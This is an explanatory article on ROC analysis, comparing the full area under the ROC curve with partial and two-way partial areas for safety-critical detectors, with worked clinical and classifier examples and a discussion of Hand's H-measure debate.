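# Partial AUC and Restricted Operating Regions: When the Full ROC Area Misleads for Safety-Critical Decisions

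## What do the ROC curve, its full area and a partial area measure?

Most detectors, whether a laboratory test, a machine-learning model or a radiologist, first give each case a score, a number that rises with suspicion. A case that scores above a threshold then raises an alarm, and a case below it passes.

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, is a graph of how a detector performs as its threshold changes. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, hence the name, and psychologists, doctors and machine-learning researchers later adopted it. The area under the whole curve (the AUC, or full area) summarizes the graph in one number, which has become the usual grade for a medical test or a classifier. A partial area does the same for one stretch of the curve, usually the stretch where someone would be willing to run the detector.

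### From scores to a curve

The percentage of a detector's decisions that are right is a poor measure of its performance. As Metz (2006) explains in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, if 1% of patients have a disease, a test that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. Two separate rates avoid this problem. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the detector flags. Doctors call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers often call it recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that the detector wrongly flags, and one minus the FPR is what doctors call specificity. Because the TPR is calculated only from positives and the FPR only from negatives, neither changes when positives become rarer, as long as the threshold stays the same and the cases are otherwise of the same kind.

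Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, printed a small set of real scores. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). In truth 51 patients had disease and 58 did not. The rating is the score, and there are four useful places to put the threshold:

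| Ratings that count as an alarm | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 33 of 51 = 0.65 | 2 of 58 = 0.03 |
| 4 or 5 | 44 of 51 = 0.86 | 13 of 58 = 0.22 |
| 3 to 5 | 46 of 51 = 0.90 | 19 of 58 = 0.33 |
| 2 to 5 | 48 of 51 = 0.94 | 25 of 58 = 0.43 |

Each row is an operating point, the FPR and TPR at one threshold. The ROC curve plots the four points with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and connects them in a line from (0, 0), where nothing raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where everything does. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge to the top-left corner. Guessing produces the diagonal, because a guesser flags the same share of positives as of negatives.

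A single operating point gives both error rates, but comparing two readers' points doesn't show whether they differ in skill or only in how readily they recommend a biopsy. Metz illustrates this with two equally skilled radiologists who read mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality, and the other waits for stronger signs. The first finds more cancers but also orders more needless biopsies. Their points lie on the same ROC curve, which shows that they differ only in the threshold they use.

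### The full area as an average and as a probability

Write $\text{TPR}(u)$ for the TPR at the threshold where the FPR equals $u$. The full area is

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du .$$

The FPR runs from 0 to 1, so this integral is the average TPR, with every FPR weighted equally. A perfect detector has a full area of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

The same number is also a probability, the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The argument is short. Pick one negative and put the threshold exactly at its score. The FPR at that threshold is the share of negatives that score higher. The TPR is the share of positives that score higher, in other words the chance that a random positive outscores this particular negative. Now do the same with every other negative. The top-ranked negative gives an FPR near 0, the middle one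 gives 0.5 and the lowest gives an FPR near 1, so a pass through all the negatives sweeps evenly through all the FPRs. Averaging the TPR over FPRs and averaging the chance of a correct ranking over negatives are therefore the same operation, and

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big),$$

where $s$ is the score, $x^+$ a random positive and $x^-$ a random negative. The argument holds whatever shape the two sets of scores have. They need not follow bell curves.

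To calculate the area from a finite sample, we compare every positive with every negative and give each pair 1 point if the positive ranks higher, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. The mean score is known as the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic, and it exactly equals the area under the straight lines that join the points of the curve. The CT reader's ratings make 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. For example, 33 diseased patients and two healthy ones share the top rating, which makes 66 ties worth 33 points. All the pairs together total 2,642 points, so the area is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893.

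But there is little reason to weight every FPR equally. About 0.55 of the CT reader's full area of 0.89 comes from FPRs above 0.43, where the reader would call at least 25 of the 58 healthy patients abnormal. Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, object that the full area covers "regions of the ROC space in which one would never operate". Including these regions is a problem when it changes how detectors rank. This can happen when curves cross, and Metz warns that the curve with the smaller full area may then be the higher one in the range that matters to the clinic.

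### Keeping only part of the curve

A partial area fixes this by integrating over only part of the curve. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, showed how to compute this area and estimate its variance. Her example compared readings of head CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history, over a range of FPRs that she fixed in advance. Thompson and Zucchini (1989), in *On the statistical analysis of ROC curves*, introduced the same index. Both papers use the binormal curve, which arises when positive and negative scores each follow a normal distribution.

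A partial area is still an average over a range, so it can disagree with a comparison at one point. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, recount McClish's result that the two CT curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

For a range of FPRs from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the partial area is

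$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta \text{TPR}(u)\,du .$$

Usually $\alpha$ is 0, and "partial area" without further detail means the average TPR over FPRs from 0 to $\beta$. Some authors don't divide by the width of the FPR range, or rescale differently, so a number reported without its definition can be ambiguous. With the average, a perfect detector still scores 1, but guessing scores $\beta/2$ instead of 0.5. For $\beta=0.1$, guessing scores 0.05, so a partial area of 0.4 is eight times the chance value, even though a full area of 0.4 would be worse than chance.

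Dodd and Pepe gave the partial area a corresponding interpretation as a probability. Restricting the FPR to values below $\beta$ means drawing the random negative only from the highest-scoring fraction $\beta$ of negatives. The partial area is therefore the probability that a random positive outscores a randomly chosen *hard* negative from this group. With $\beta = 0.01$, the comparison excludes the 99% of negatives with the lowest scores but keeps all the positives.

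The estimate from data follows directly. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, write it as follows, for $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, with $k=\lceil \beta n\rceil$ (that is, $\beta n$ rounded up):

$$\widehat{\text{pAUC}}(0,\beta)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big(s(x_i^+)>s(x_{(j)}^-)\big).$$

The symbol $x_{(j)}^-$ stands for the negative with the $j$-th highest score, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The formula gives the average, over the $k$ highest-scoring negatives, of the share of positives that score above each one. If $\alpha$ is above 0, the sum also skips the first $\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor$ negatives. The scores determine which negatives are in the top $k$, so changing the detector can change which negatives the sum includes,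 and this matters a great deal for training.

Dodd and Pepe also showed an advantage of estimating the partial area by counting pairs instead of fitting a smooth curve. They simulated a test that gives clearly raised scores to 30% of diseased people and scores just like those of healthy people to the other 70%, so the ROC curve is not binormal. One curve-fitting method, fitted only to the range of interest, underestimated the partial area by 18% for FPRs up to 0.05 and by 40% for FPRs up to 0.2. The pair-counting estimate had very little bias. It had moderately more sampling noise when the binormal assumption was correct, but Dodd and Pepe still recommended it. That seems the right choice for a detector whose score distribution is unknown.

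### Nine cases by hand

Narasimhan and Agarwal illustrate the difference between the two areas with two scoring functions and nine cases, four positive and five negative.

| | All nine scores, from highest to lowest (a plus sign marks a positive) |
|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 9.1+, 8.5, 8.1, 6.8+, 6.1+, 5.7+, 4.2, 3.6, 2.3 |
| Scorer 2 | 9.9+, 8.7+, 7.6, 5.3, 4.9, 4.4, 3.3+, 2.1+, 0.8 |

Start with Scorer 1 and its highest negative, 8.5. Only one positive, 9.1, is above it, so the share is 1/4. The next negative, 8.1, also has one positive above it. All four positives are above 4.2, 3.6 and 2.3. For Scorer 2, the positives 9.9 and 8.7 are above every negative, while 3.3 and 2.1 are above only the last, 0.8. The shares, from the highest negative to the lowest, are:

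| Share of positives above the negative ranked | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |

The last column is the full area, and Scorer 1 wins it by 0.70 to 0.60. For the partial area with $\beta=0.2$, $k$ is $5\times 0.2=1$, so only the first column counts. Scorer 2 wins by 0.50 to 0.25. (Narasimhan and Agarwal state the comparison for FPRs from 0.1 to 0.2. With five negatives, the rounding picks out the same single case.)

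Both numbers are correct. Scorer 2 ranks half the positives above every negative, so its user can find half of them with no false alarms. The other half are near the bottom of the list, so finding them means also flagging four of the five negatives. Scorer 1 ranks two negatives near the top, and a user who accepts those two false alarms finds all the positives. With $\beta = 0.6$, the first three columns count and the scorers tie at 0.50. For larger $\beta$, Scorer 1 is ahead. The choice between them depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate, which the full area does not take into account.

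### Floors on recall

Some users have the opposite problem. A test that must not miss a deadly disease has to run at a high TPR, and its user wants to know how many false alarms that costs. Metz notes that the full area can also be read sideways, as the average specificity over all TPRs. Jiang, Metz and Nishikawa (1996), in *A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests*, restricted this sideways average to TPRs above a floor. With $r$ for the floor and $\text{FPR}(v)$ for the FPR at which the detector reaches a TPR of $v$, the index is

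$$\frac{1}{1-r}\int_r^1 \big(1-\text{FPR}(v)\big)\,dv .$$

The pair-counting version swaps the roles of the two classes, keeping all the negatives but only the lowest-scoring share $1-r$ of the positives, the ones the detector is most likely to miss. Carrington and colleagues describe the original application, in which a computer and radiologists separated malignant from benign findings on mammograms. With a sensitivity floor of 0.9, the computer's curve was significantly better than the radiologists' (p = 0.03), but the difference in full area was not significant (p = 0.21).

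In the nine-case table, a recall floor of 0.5 leaves each scorer's two lowest positives to compare with all five negatives. Scorer 1 orders 6 of these 10 pairs correctly and Scorer 2 orders 2, so Scorer 1 is much better for a user who needs high recall.

Some jobs also set limits on both sensitivity and specificity. The World Health Organization requires a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70% for community screening for tuberculosis (Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues, 2024, *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*). For rapid antigen tests for SARS-CoV-2, it requires a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 97%. Each pair of limits defines a rectangle in the top-left corner of the ROC plot. This rectangle is the operating region, the range of FPR and TPR pairs that would be acceptable in use.

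Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, proposed measuring only the area under the curve that lies within the FPR limit and above the TPR floor. They object that the ordinary partial area, which limits only FPR, also includes the area below the TPR floor, where no operating point is acceptable. They draw two crossing curves for which that extra area is large enough to change which curve ranks higher.

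The two-way partial area for an FPR of at most $\beta$ and a TPR of at least $r$ is also a probability. It is the chance that a random positive is among the lowest-scoring share $1-r$ of positives, a random negative is among the highest-scoring share $\beta$ of negatives, and the positive scores higher than the negative. It is at most $\beta(1-r)$, the area of the rectangle. The estimate is the number of pairs that meet all three conditions divided by $mn$, the number of all pairs.

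In the nine cases, the ordinary partial areas tie at 0.50 when $\beta=0.6$, but adding the second limit, a floor of $r=0.5$, separates the two scorers. The floor leaves two positives and three negatives for each scorer, which make six pairs. Scorer 1 orders two of them correctly, so its two-way area is 2/20 = 0.10 out of a possible 0.30. Scorer 2 orders none correctly, so its curve runs along the bottom edge of the rectangle and its two-way area is 0.

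Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a faster way to compute the two-way area. When the curve passes through the rectangle, this area equals the undivided FPR-limited area, plus the undivided TPR-limited area, minus the full area, plus $r(1-\beta)$. For Scorer 1 that is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.10, the same value as before. Counting pairs takes time proportional to $mn$, whereas ordinary ROC software can compute the three areas with little more than a sort.

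Carrington and colleagues also object that the one-sided partial area treats the two classes unequally. The full area is both an average TPR and an average specificity, whereas the FPR-limited area is only an average TPR, and the negatives just set the ends of its range. The alternative they propose adds half the area below the chosen piece of curve to half the area to its right, so the values for successive pieces sum to the full area. Their claim that the ordinary partial area has no defined relation to the probability of a correct ranking is too strong, because Dodd and Pepe had given one. The FPR-limited area does lose the symmetry, but that may not matter to someone who cares about a cap on false alarms.

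### Rare positives and the price of a small FPR

Whether an FPR of 1% is low enough depends on how rare the positives are, but the ROC curve does not change with their rarity. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical defence that screens 100,000 interactions for attempts at deception. One interaction in a thousand is an attack, and the defence has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It stops 90 of the 100 attacks and interrupts 999 of the 99,900 harmless interactions. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. If attacks were ten times as common, the same defence with the same ROC curve would have a precision of 47.6%.

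The general rule, with $\pi$ for the share of cases that are positive, is

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}=\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If one input in a thousand is an attack, there are 999 negatives for each positive. A defence that catches 90% of attacks would then need an FPR of about 0.09% to raise only one false alarm for each true one.

Figures from real screening are similar. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German breast-screening programme. Radiologists, some of them with AI support, recalled 19,330 women for further tests and found cancer in 2,881. The other 16,449 recalls were false alarms. These were only about 3.6% of the women in whom screening found no cancer, but 85% of all recalls.

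The same problem affects software that monitors AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has a full area of 0.879, which most readers would call good. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with 2% of runs under attack, it produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Another detector has a full area of 0.936 and still produces about three false alerts per true one.

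Whether three false alerts, or twelve, are too many depends on how much disruption each one causes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example that a callback before a high-value transfer can justify more false alarms than a block on routine calls. The false-alarm budget is the highest FPR that the people or systems handling the alarms can tolerate, and it is the natural first choice for $\beta$.

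## When does the full area favour the wrong classifier?

If one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's at every FPR, that classifier is better by the full area and by every partial area, because its TPR is higher at every point. Researchers call this dominance, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) gives it as the intuitive reason for summarizing a curve by its area. *Resolving power* (2023) recounts a proof by Davis and Goadrich that a dominant classifier also has the larger area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against TPR.

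The full and partial areas can disagree only when the curves cross. Each classifier is then better on one side of the crossing, and the full area offsets one classifier's gains against the other's, including gains at FPRs where nobody would run the system. The classifier with the larger full area can therefore be worse in the region of use, though the same classifier may be ahead on both measures.

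### Two classifiers with nearly the same area

The binormal curve, which comes from normally distributed scores, makes this easy to calculate. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fix its whole shape:

$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\big(a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\big),\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Classifier A has $a=2$ and $b=1$, and classifier B has $a=1.6$ and $b=0.5$. The full areas are $\Phi(1.414)=0.921$ for A and $\Phi(1.431)=0.924$ for B, and most reports would round both to 0.92.

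Suppose the user can tolerate an FPR of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$, A's TPR is $\Phi(2-2.33)=0.37$ and B's is $\Phi(1.6-1.16)=0.67$. A is better for a user who needs a TPR of 95%, because it reaches that TPR with fewer false alarms.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Full area | 0.921 | 0.924 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 37% | 67% |
| Partial area, β = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 36% | 54% |
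| Average specificity over TPRs above 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The curves cross where $2+x=1.6+0.5x$, with $x=\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$. That gives $x=-0.8$, an FPR of about 21%, where both classifiers catch 88% of positives.

The difference comes from how widely the positives' scores spread. If the scores are scaled so that the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the positives have mean $a/b$ and standard deviation $1/b$. These are 2 and 1 for A, and 3.2 and 2 for B. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, and two thirds of B's positives score above it, whereas most of A's score below it. The lowest 5% of A's positives score under 0.36, while the lowest 5% of B's score under −0.09, which is below the average negative. To catch the other 95% of positives, B's user has to flag more than half the negatives.

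A detector like B identifies some positives with near certainty but rarely detects others. For example, an inspection system might detect every crack but few faint stains. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) points out, in the context of factory faults, that curves that behave differently can have the same full area.

In the table, B's full area is only 0.002 larger than A's, but this slight lead favours the wrong classifier for a user who needs 95% TPR. A small change to A makes the full area clearly favour the wrong classifier for a user who needs 1% FPR. Raising A's $a$ from 2 to 2.1 increases its full area to 0.931, against B's 0.924, but at 1% FPR A still catches only 41% of positives, against B's 67%.

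The partial area can also favour the wrong classifier if the region contains the crossing. At an FPR of 30%, the original A catches 93% of positives and B catches 91%. But the partial area with β = 0.3 still favours B, because B's lead at low FPRs outweighs A's lead after the crossing. For this pair, B has the larger partial area for every β up to 1. A user who will run the system at 30% FPR should compare the curves there, or start the region at an FPR above zero.

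Carrington, Manuel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy*, describe a related way for the full area to mislead. A model's full area may rise by two points only because the model ranks low-risk patients better against each other, which would not change the doctor's decisions about who is at high risk.

### How often does the choice of measure change the winner?

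Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects ROC curves to cross often. Developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so the classifiers they compare are similar and their curves are likely to cross somewhere. Hand cites a 1998 experiment in which Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi ran a variety of classifiers on ten datasets, and a single classifier dominated all the others on only one dataset. This result overstates how often any two curves cross, because a classifier fails to dominate if its curve crosses even one other. Curves from a finite test set are also noisy, so some crossings are due to chance.

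*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two prediction models that the same AI coding agent built in separate runs, one with a full area of 0.7695 and the other with 0.7471. It works out the consequences for a hypothetical team that receives a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review only the highest-scoring ones.

| Cases reviewed each month | Approximate FPR | Positives caught, model with area 0.7695 | Positives caught, model with area 0.7471 |
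|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1.9% | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3,714 | 3,462 |

The model with the larger area is worse for the team with the least capacity. If a false alarm costs \$10 and a miss costs \$100, the model costs that team about \$4,500 more a month than the other model, but it saves a team that can review 100,000 cases about \$27,700. These figures are illustrative, because the same test data was used to both select and score the two models, and a gap of 41 cases could easily be noise.

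The largest recent count is in *TabBioMed*, where Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models on 48 two-class datasets from medicine and biology. They tuned nearly all the models for the full ROC area on validation data. They then ranked the models on held-out data, first by that area and then by the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the low-FPR end. The best model changed on 19 of the 48 datasets. It changed on 7 of the 25 datasets where neither class was more than twice as large as the other, and on 12 of the 23 more imbalanced ones.

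The two rankings were nevertheless very similar overall, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). Their top threes typically had two models in common. Many of the changes at the top were probably nearly tied models swapping places. Over the benchmark's full set of 94 datasets, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten best-ranked models. But a hospital that deploys one model cares which one ranks first, and that changed much more often than the correlation would suggest.

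*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common advice to switch to the precision–recall area when positives are rare. According to its analysis, the two areas differ in whether they reward fewer false positives above low thresholds or above high ones, so the choice between them should depend on the intended use and not on how rare the positives are. That fits the example of A and B, whose curves would be the same, and cross at the same point, at any prevalence.

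Other recent comparisons give mixed answers:

- *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors that warn when the surroundings of a reinforcement-learning system no longer resemble its training. For each of nine kinds of anomaly, it picked the best detector by full area and the best by FPR at 95% TPR. The two picks were the same for eight of the nine.
- *REALIS* (2026) ranked detectors of AI-generated images by full area and by F1, a score that combines precision and recall at one threshold. On its Expert test images the rank correlation was only 0.35.
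- *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) studied systems that may decline to answer when unsure. It replaced one area measure with another, neither of them an ROC area, and the top three of 13 methods changed on 5 of 6 datasets. The rankings were averages over 500 resamples of the test data, which makes chance a less likely explanation.
- Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, ranked four classifiers on two datasets by ten measures that each use a single threshold. The order changed radically from one measure to the next.

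The low correlation in *REALIS* comes from the choice of threshold rather than from crossing curves. All the detectors ran at a default threshold of 0.5, which suited some of them badly. One flagged fewer than 0.05% of real images, and another flagged 59% and came second by F1. A detector can rank images well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. Moving the threshold would fix that without changing the curve, but it can't fix a crossing.

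None of these counts comes from comparing the full area with a partial area under the same curves, so they give only a rough idea of how often the two would pick different winners. The closest tests of a restricted region are the precision–recall comparison, where the winner changed on 40% of datasets, and the comparison at 95% TPR, where it changed for one anomaly type in nine.

### Hand's objection and the reply

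Crossing curves are an old worry. Hand argued in 2009 that the full area has a deeper flaw, which would remain even if researchers looked out for crossings. The argument starts from the cost of errors. Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss cost $1-c$, so that $c=0.9$ means a false alarm is nine times as serious as a miss. With $\pi$ for the share of cases that are positive, the average cost per case at threshold $t$ is

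$$L(c,t)=c\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)+(1-c)\,\pi\,\big(1-\text{TPR}(t)\big).$$

If a case's score implies a probability $p$ of being positive, raising an alarm has an expected loss of $c(1-p)$, and letting the case pass has an expected loss of $(1-c)p$. These are equal when $p=c$, so the best threshold for each $c$ is the score at which a case has probability $c$ of being positive.

Usually nobody knows $c$ when they compare classifiers, so it is natural to average the lowest achievable cost over the plausible values of $c$, giving likelier values more weight. Hand proved that if the weights follow the classifier's own distribution of probabilities over all cases, this average is $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$. (For curves with dents, the result applies to the smoothed outline.) But a classifier with a different distribution gets different weights.

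With equal numbers of positives and negatives, 24% of all cases have a probability of being positive above 0.9 under A, and 33% do under B. Ranking the two by full area therefore means assuming a 24% chance that a false alarm will be at least nine times as serious as a miss if the hospital buys A, and a 33% chance if it buys B. This makes no sense, because the harm of a false alarm depends on the hospital and its patients, not on which classifier it buys. Hand compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

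Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default the weights are highest at $c=0.5$ and fall to zero at both extremes, but users who know more about their costs can substitute their own. H ranges from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. On a small set of bank customers, a model that used age, family and phone ownership had a full area of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A model that used housing and debt payments had a larger full area, 0.591, but a smaller H, 0.035. The two measures can therefore rank models in opposite orders on real data, but this example is weak evidence that the disagreement matters, since both models were poor and the gap in H is tiny.

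Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem arises from one of Hand's assumptions, that the user always finds the best threshold for the costs. They consider this too optimistic, because a threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on new data. Their version chooses the threshold without reference to the costs: pick any case at random and use its score. The cost $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. When the two classes are equally common, the expected cost is then

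$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}+\frac14 .$$

The rule for choosing the threshold and the spread of costs are now the same for every classifier, and a larger full area always means a lower expected cost. Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4, because a threshold chosen at random is often bad. Flach and colleagues also point out that the H measure is closely related to an existing tool, the area under the cost curve, and that the H measure's default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

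Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept that this interpretation is correct but object to the random threshold, which makes a user as likely to flag nearly everybody as hardly anybody. For a disease that affects one person in two million, no doctor would consider flagging 90% of the population. Their earlier paper, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2013), reached a similar conclusion about screening programmes that can follow up only a fixed share of people. For these programmes, the full area treats all classifiers alike, but the weights it gives to different shares are seldom if ever appropriate.

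In the same paper, Hand and Anagnostopoulos show that the incoherence doesn't depend on costs. It arises for any user who flags a case whenever its own probability is above a threshold, because using the full area then means assuming that the likely thresholds differ from classifier to classifier. It disappears only when outside information also affects the decision, such as a limit on the share of cases that the user can follow up. Even then, the objection to the weights remains, and it also motivates the partial area. Someone with a false-alarm budget sets the threshold by FPR, and a partial area with the same β applies the same weights over FPR to A and to B. Hand's original argument still applies in part, because, apart from artificial cases, two classifiers can't have the same weights over FPR and the same weights over costs, so an evaluator has to decide which to hold fixed. Hand thinks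 costs should come first, but for a team whose real limit is the number of alarms it can handle, FPR seems the better choice. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later turned this into a general rule that evaluators should use the measure that equals the expected loss under the method that will set the threshold.

### The case for keeping the full area

The full area requires no choice of region, so two laboratories with the same scores will report the same number, and neither can pick the part of the curve that favours its own model. Hand lists this objectivity among the full area's merits. The estimate also uses every positive and every negative, whereas a partial area with β = 0.01 and 1,000 negatives depends on only ten of the negatives.

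The full area is most useful early in development, when nobody knows the conditions the classifier will be used in. A developer who sells a classifier to many clinics, each with its own patients and capacity, can't choose one β for all of them. Hand and colleagues say that measures averaged over thresholds suit this situation, but warn that the resulting ranking may not hold in practice if only a small range of thresholds is relevant. A classifier with a much larger full area can still do worse at a very small FPR. Suppose a test scores 30% of positives above every negative and scores the rest at random. Its full area is only 0.65, but at an FPR of 0.1% it catches about 30% of positives, while classifier A, with a full area of 0.92, catches 14%.

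*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) ranked six models, one of them a random guesser, on 156 datasets with varying shares of positives. Of all the measures it tried, the full area gave the most stable ranking. This is an advantage over measures such as F1, which depend on how common positives are, but it doesn't count against the partial area, which also uses only the TPR and the FPR. A stable ranking can also be wrong for a particular use. The full area would put B slightly ahead of A at any prevalence, which is the wrong order for a user who needs 95% TPR.

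*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends using the full area to choose between models, arguing that a developer must pick one and that looking at their ROC curves doesn't rank them. It adds that a wide range of thresholds can matter even when the model's use is known, because some methods for reducing bias set a different threshold for each group of people and the model must perform well at all of them. When the range is limited, it recommends the partial area.

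## How should the region be chosen and its area reported?

The simplest way to choose the region is to start from the number of alarms that staff can follow up. A screening programme might test 100,000 people a year, 1% of them ill, and have the staff to follow up 5,000 alarms. If the test finds all 1,000 ill people, staff can follow up 4,000 false alarms, which is an FPR of 4.0% among the 99,000 healthy people. If it finds none of them, the FPR could be as high as 5.1%. β is therefore between 4.0% and 5.1%, and the programme can calculate this range before testing any classifier.

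Rarity barely affects this limit, but it does affect what the alarms are worth. If the illness were ten times rarer, the staff could still tolerate an FPR of about 5%, but at most 100 of their 5,000 alarms would be real. People who find one ill patient in every fifty alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. For a programme that wants at least a share $q$ of its alarms to be real, the earlier ratio of false to true alarms becomes a second limit:

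$$\text{FPR}\le \text{TPR}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With $\pi=1\%$ and $q=20\%$, the FPR can be at most 4% of the TPR. On the ROC plot this limit is a sloping line through the bottom-left corner, so a classifier that finds more positives is allowed more false alarms. Classifiers A and B, with full areas of 0.921 and 0.924, reach the limit at FPRs of 1.9% and 3.0%. If one person in a thousand is ill and $q$ stays at 20%, the FPR can be at most 0.4% of the TPR.

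This calculation is easy to get wrong. Carrington and colleagues put the yearly rate of breast cancer in Western Europe at 90 per 100,000 women, then say that a test with 100% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise 90 false alarms for every 10 true ones. At that rate, the test would raise about 100 false alarms for every 90 true ones, and their ratio would be correct only if the disease were about eight times rarer.

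### What the costs of errors imply

A limit on alarms fixes the right-hand edge of the region. A programme with capacity to spare still has to decide where to run the detector, and this depends on how bad each kind of error is. In Hand's formula for the average cost per case, a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. Lowering the threshold a little adds false alarms, at a cost of $c(1-\pi)$ per unit of FPR, and removes misses, which saves $(1-c)\pi$ times the slope of the ROC curve. It is worth lowering the threshold for as long as the saving is larger than the cost. At the best point the two are equal, so

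$$\text{slope of the ROC curve}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

ROC curves are usually steep on the left and flat on the right, so rare positives and harmful false alarms both move the best point to the left. The slope at any threshold is how common that score is among positives divided by how common it is among negatives. If the formula gives a slope of 2, the user should raise an alarm for every score that is at least twice as common among positives as among negatives.

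Suppose the screening programme considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms. It should then operate where the ROC curve's slope is 99 × 1/50 = 1.98. A's curve has a slope of $e^{-2-2x}$, where $x=\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$, and this equals 1.98 at $x=-1.34$. A should therefore run at an FPR of 9.0%, where its TPR is 74%. Among 100,000 people, that means about 8,900 false alarms and 255 misses, together equivalent to 21,700 false alarms. The same calculation for B gives an FPR of 3.6%, a TPR of 76% and a total equivalent to 15,700 false alarms.

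| A miss is as bad as | Slope needed | Best point for A (FPR, TPR) | Best point for B (FPR, TPR) | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 4.95 | 3.6%, 58% | 1.4%, 69% | 12,000 | 7,500 |
| 50 false alarms | 1.98 | 9.0%, 74% | 3.6%, 76% | 21,700 | 15,700 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.99 | 16%, 84% | 7.3%, 81% | 31,600 | 26,400 |
| 500 false alarms | 0.20 | 42%, 96% | 35%, 92% | 59,600 | 74,500 |

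Costs are per 100,000 people, in units of one false alarm. B has the lower cost until a miss is as bad as roughly 200 false alarms, and A does beyond that. Limited capacity can also rule out the threshold that the slope rule picks. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, A's best point raises about 9,600 alarms, nearly twice what the staff can follow up, so A would have to run at a stricter threshold. B's best point raises only 4,300, which is within capacity.

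The right region depends as much on how rare the illness is as on how harmful each kind of error is. If one person in a thousand is ill and a miss is still as bad as 50 false alarms, the slope needed rises to 20, and A's best FPR falls from 9% to 0.6%. A region that suits a specialist clinic can be far too wide for a general screening programme that uses the same test.

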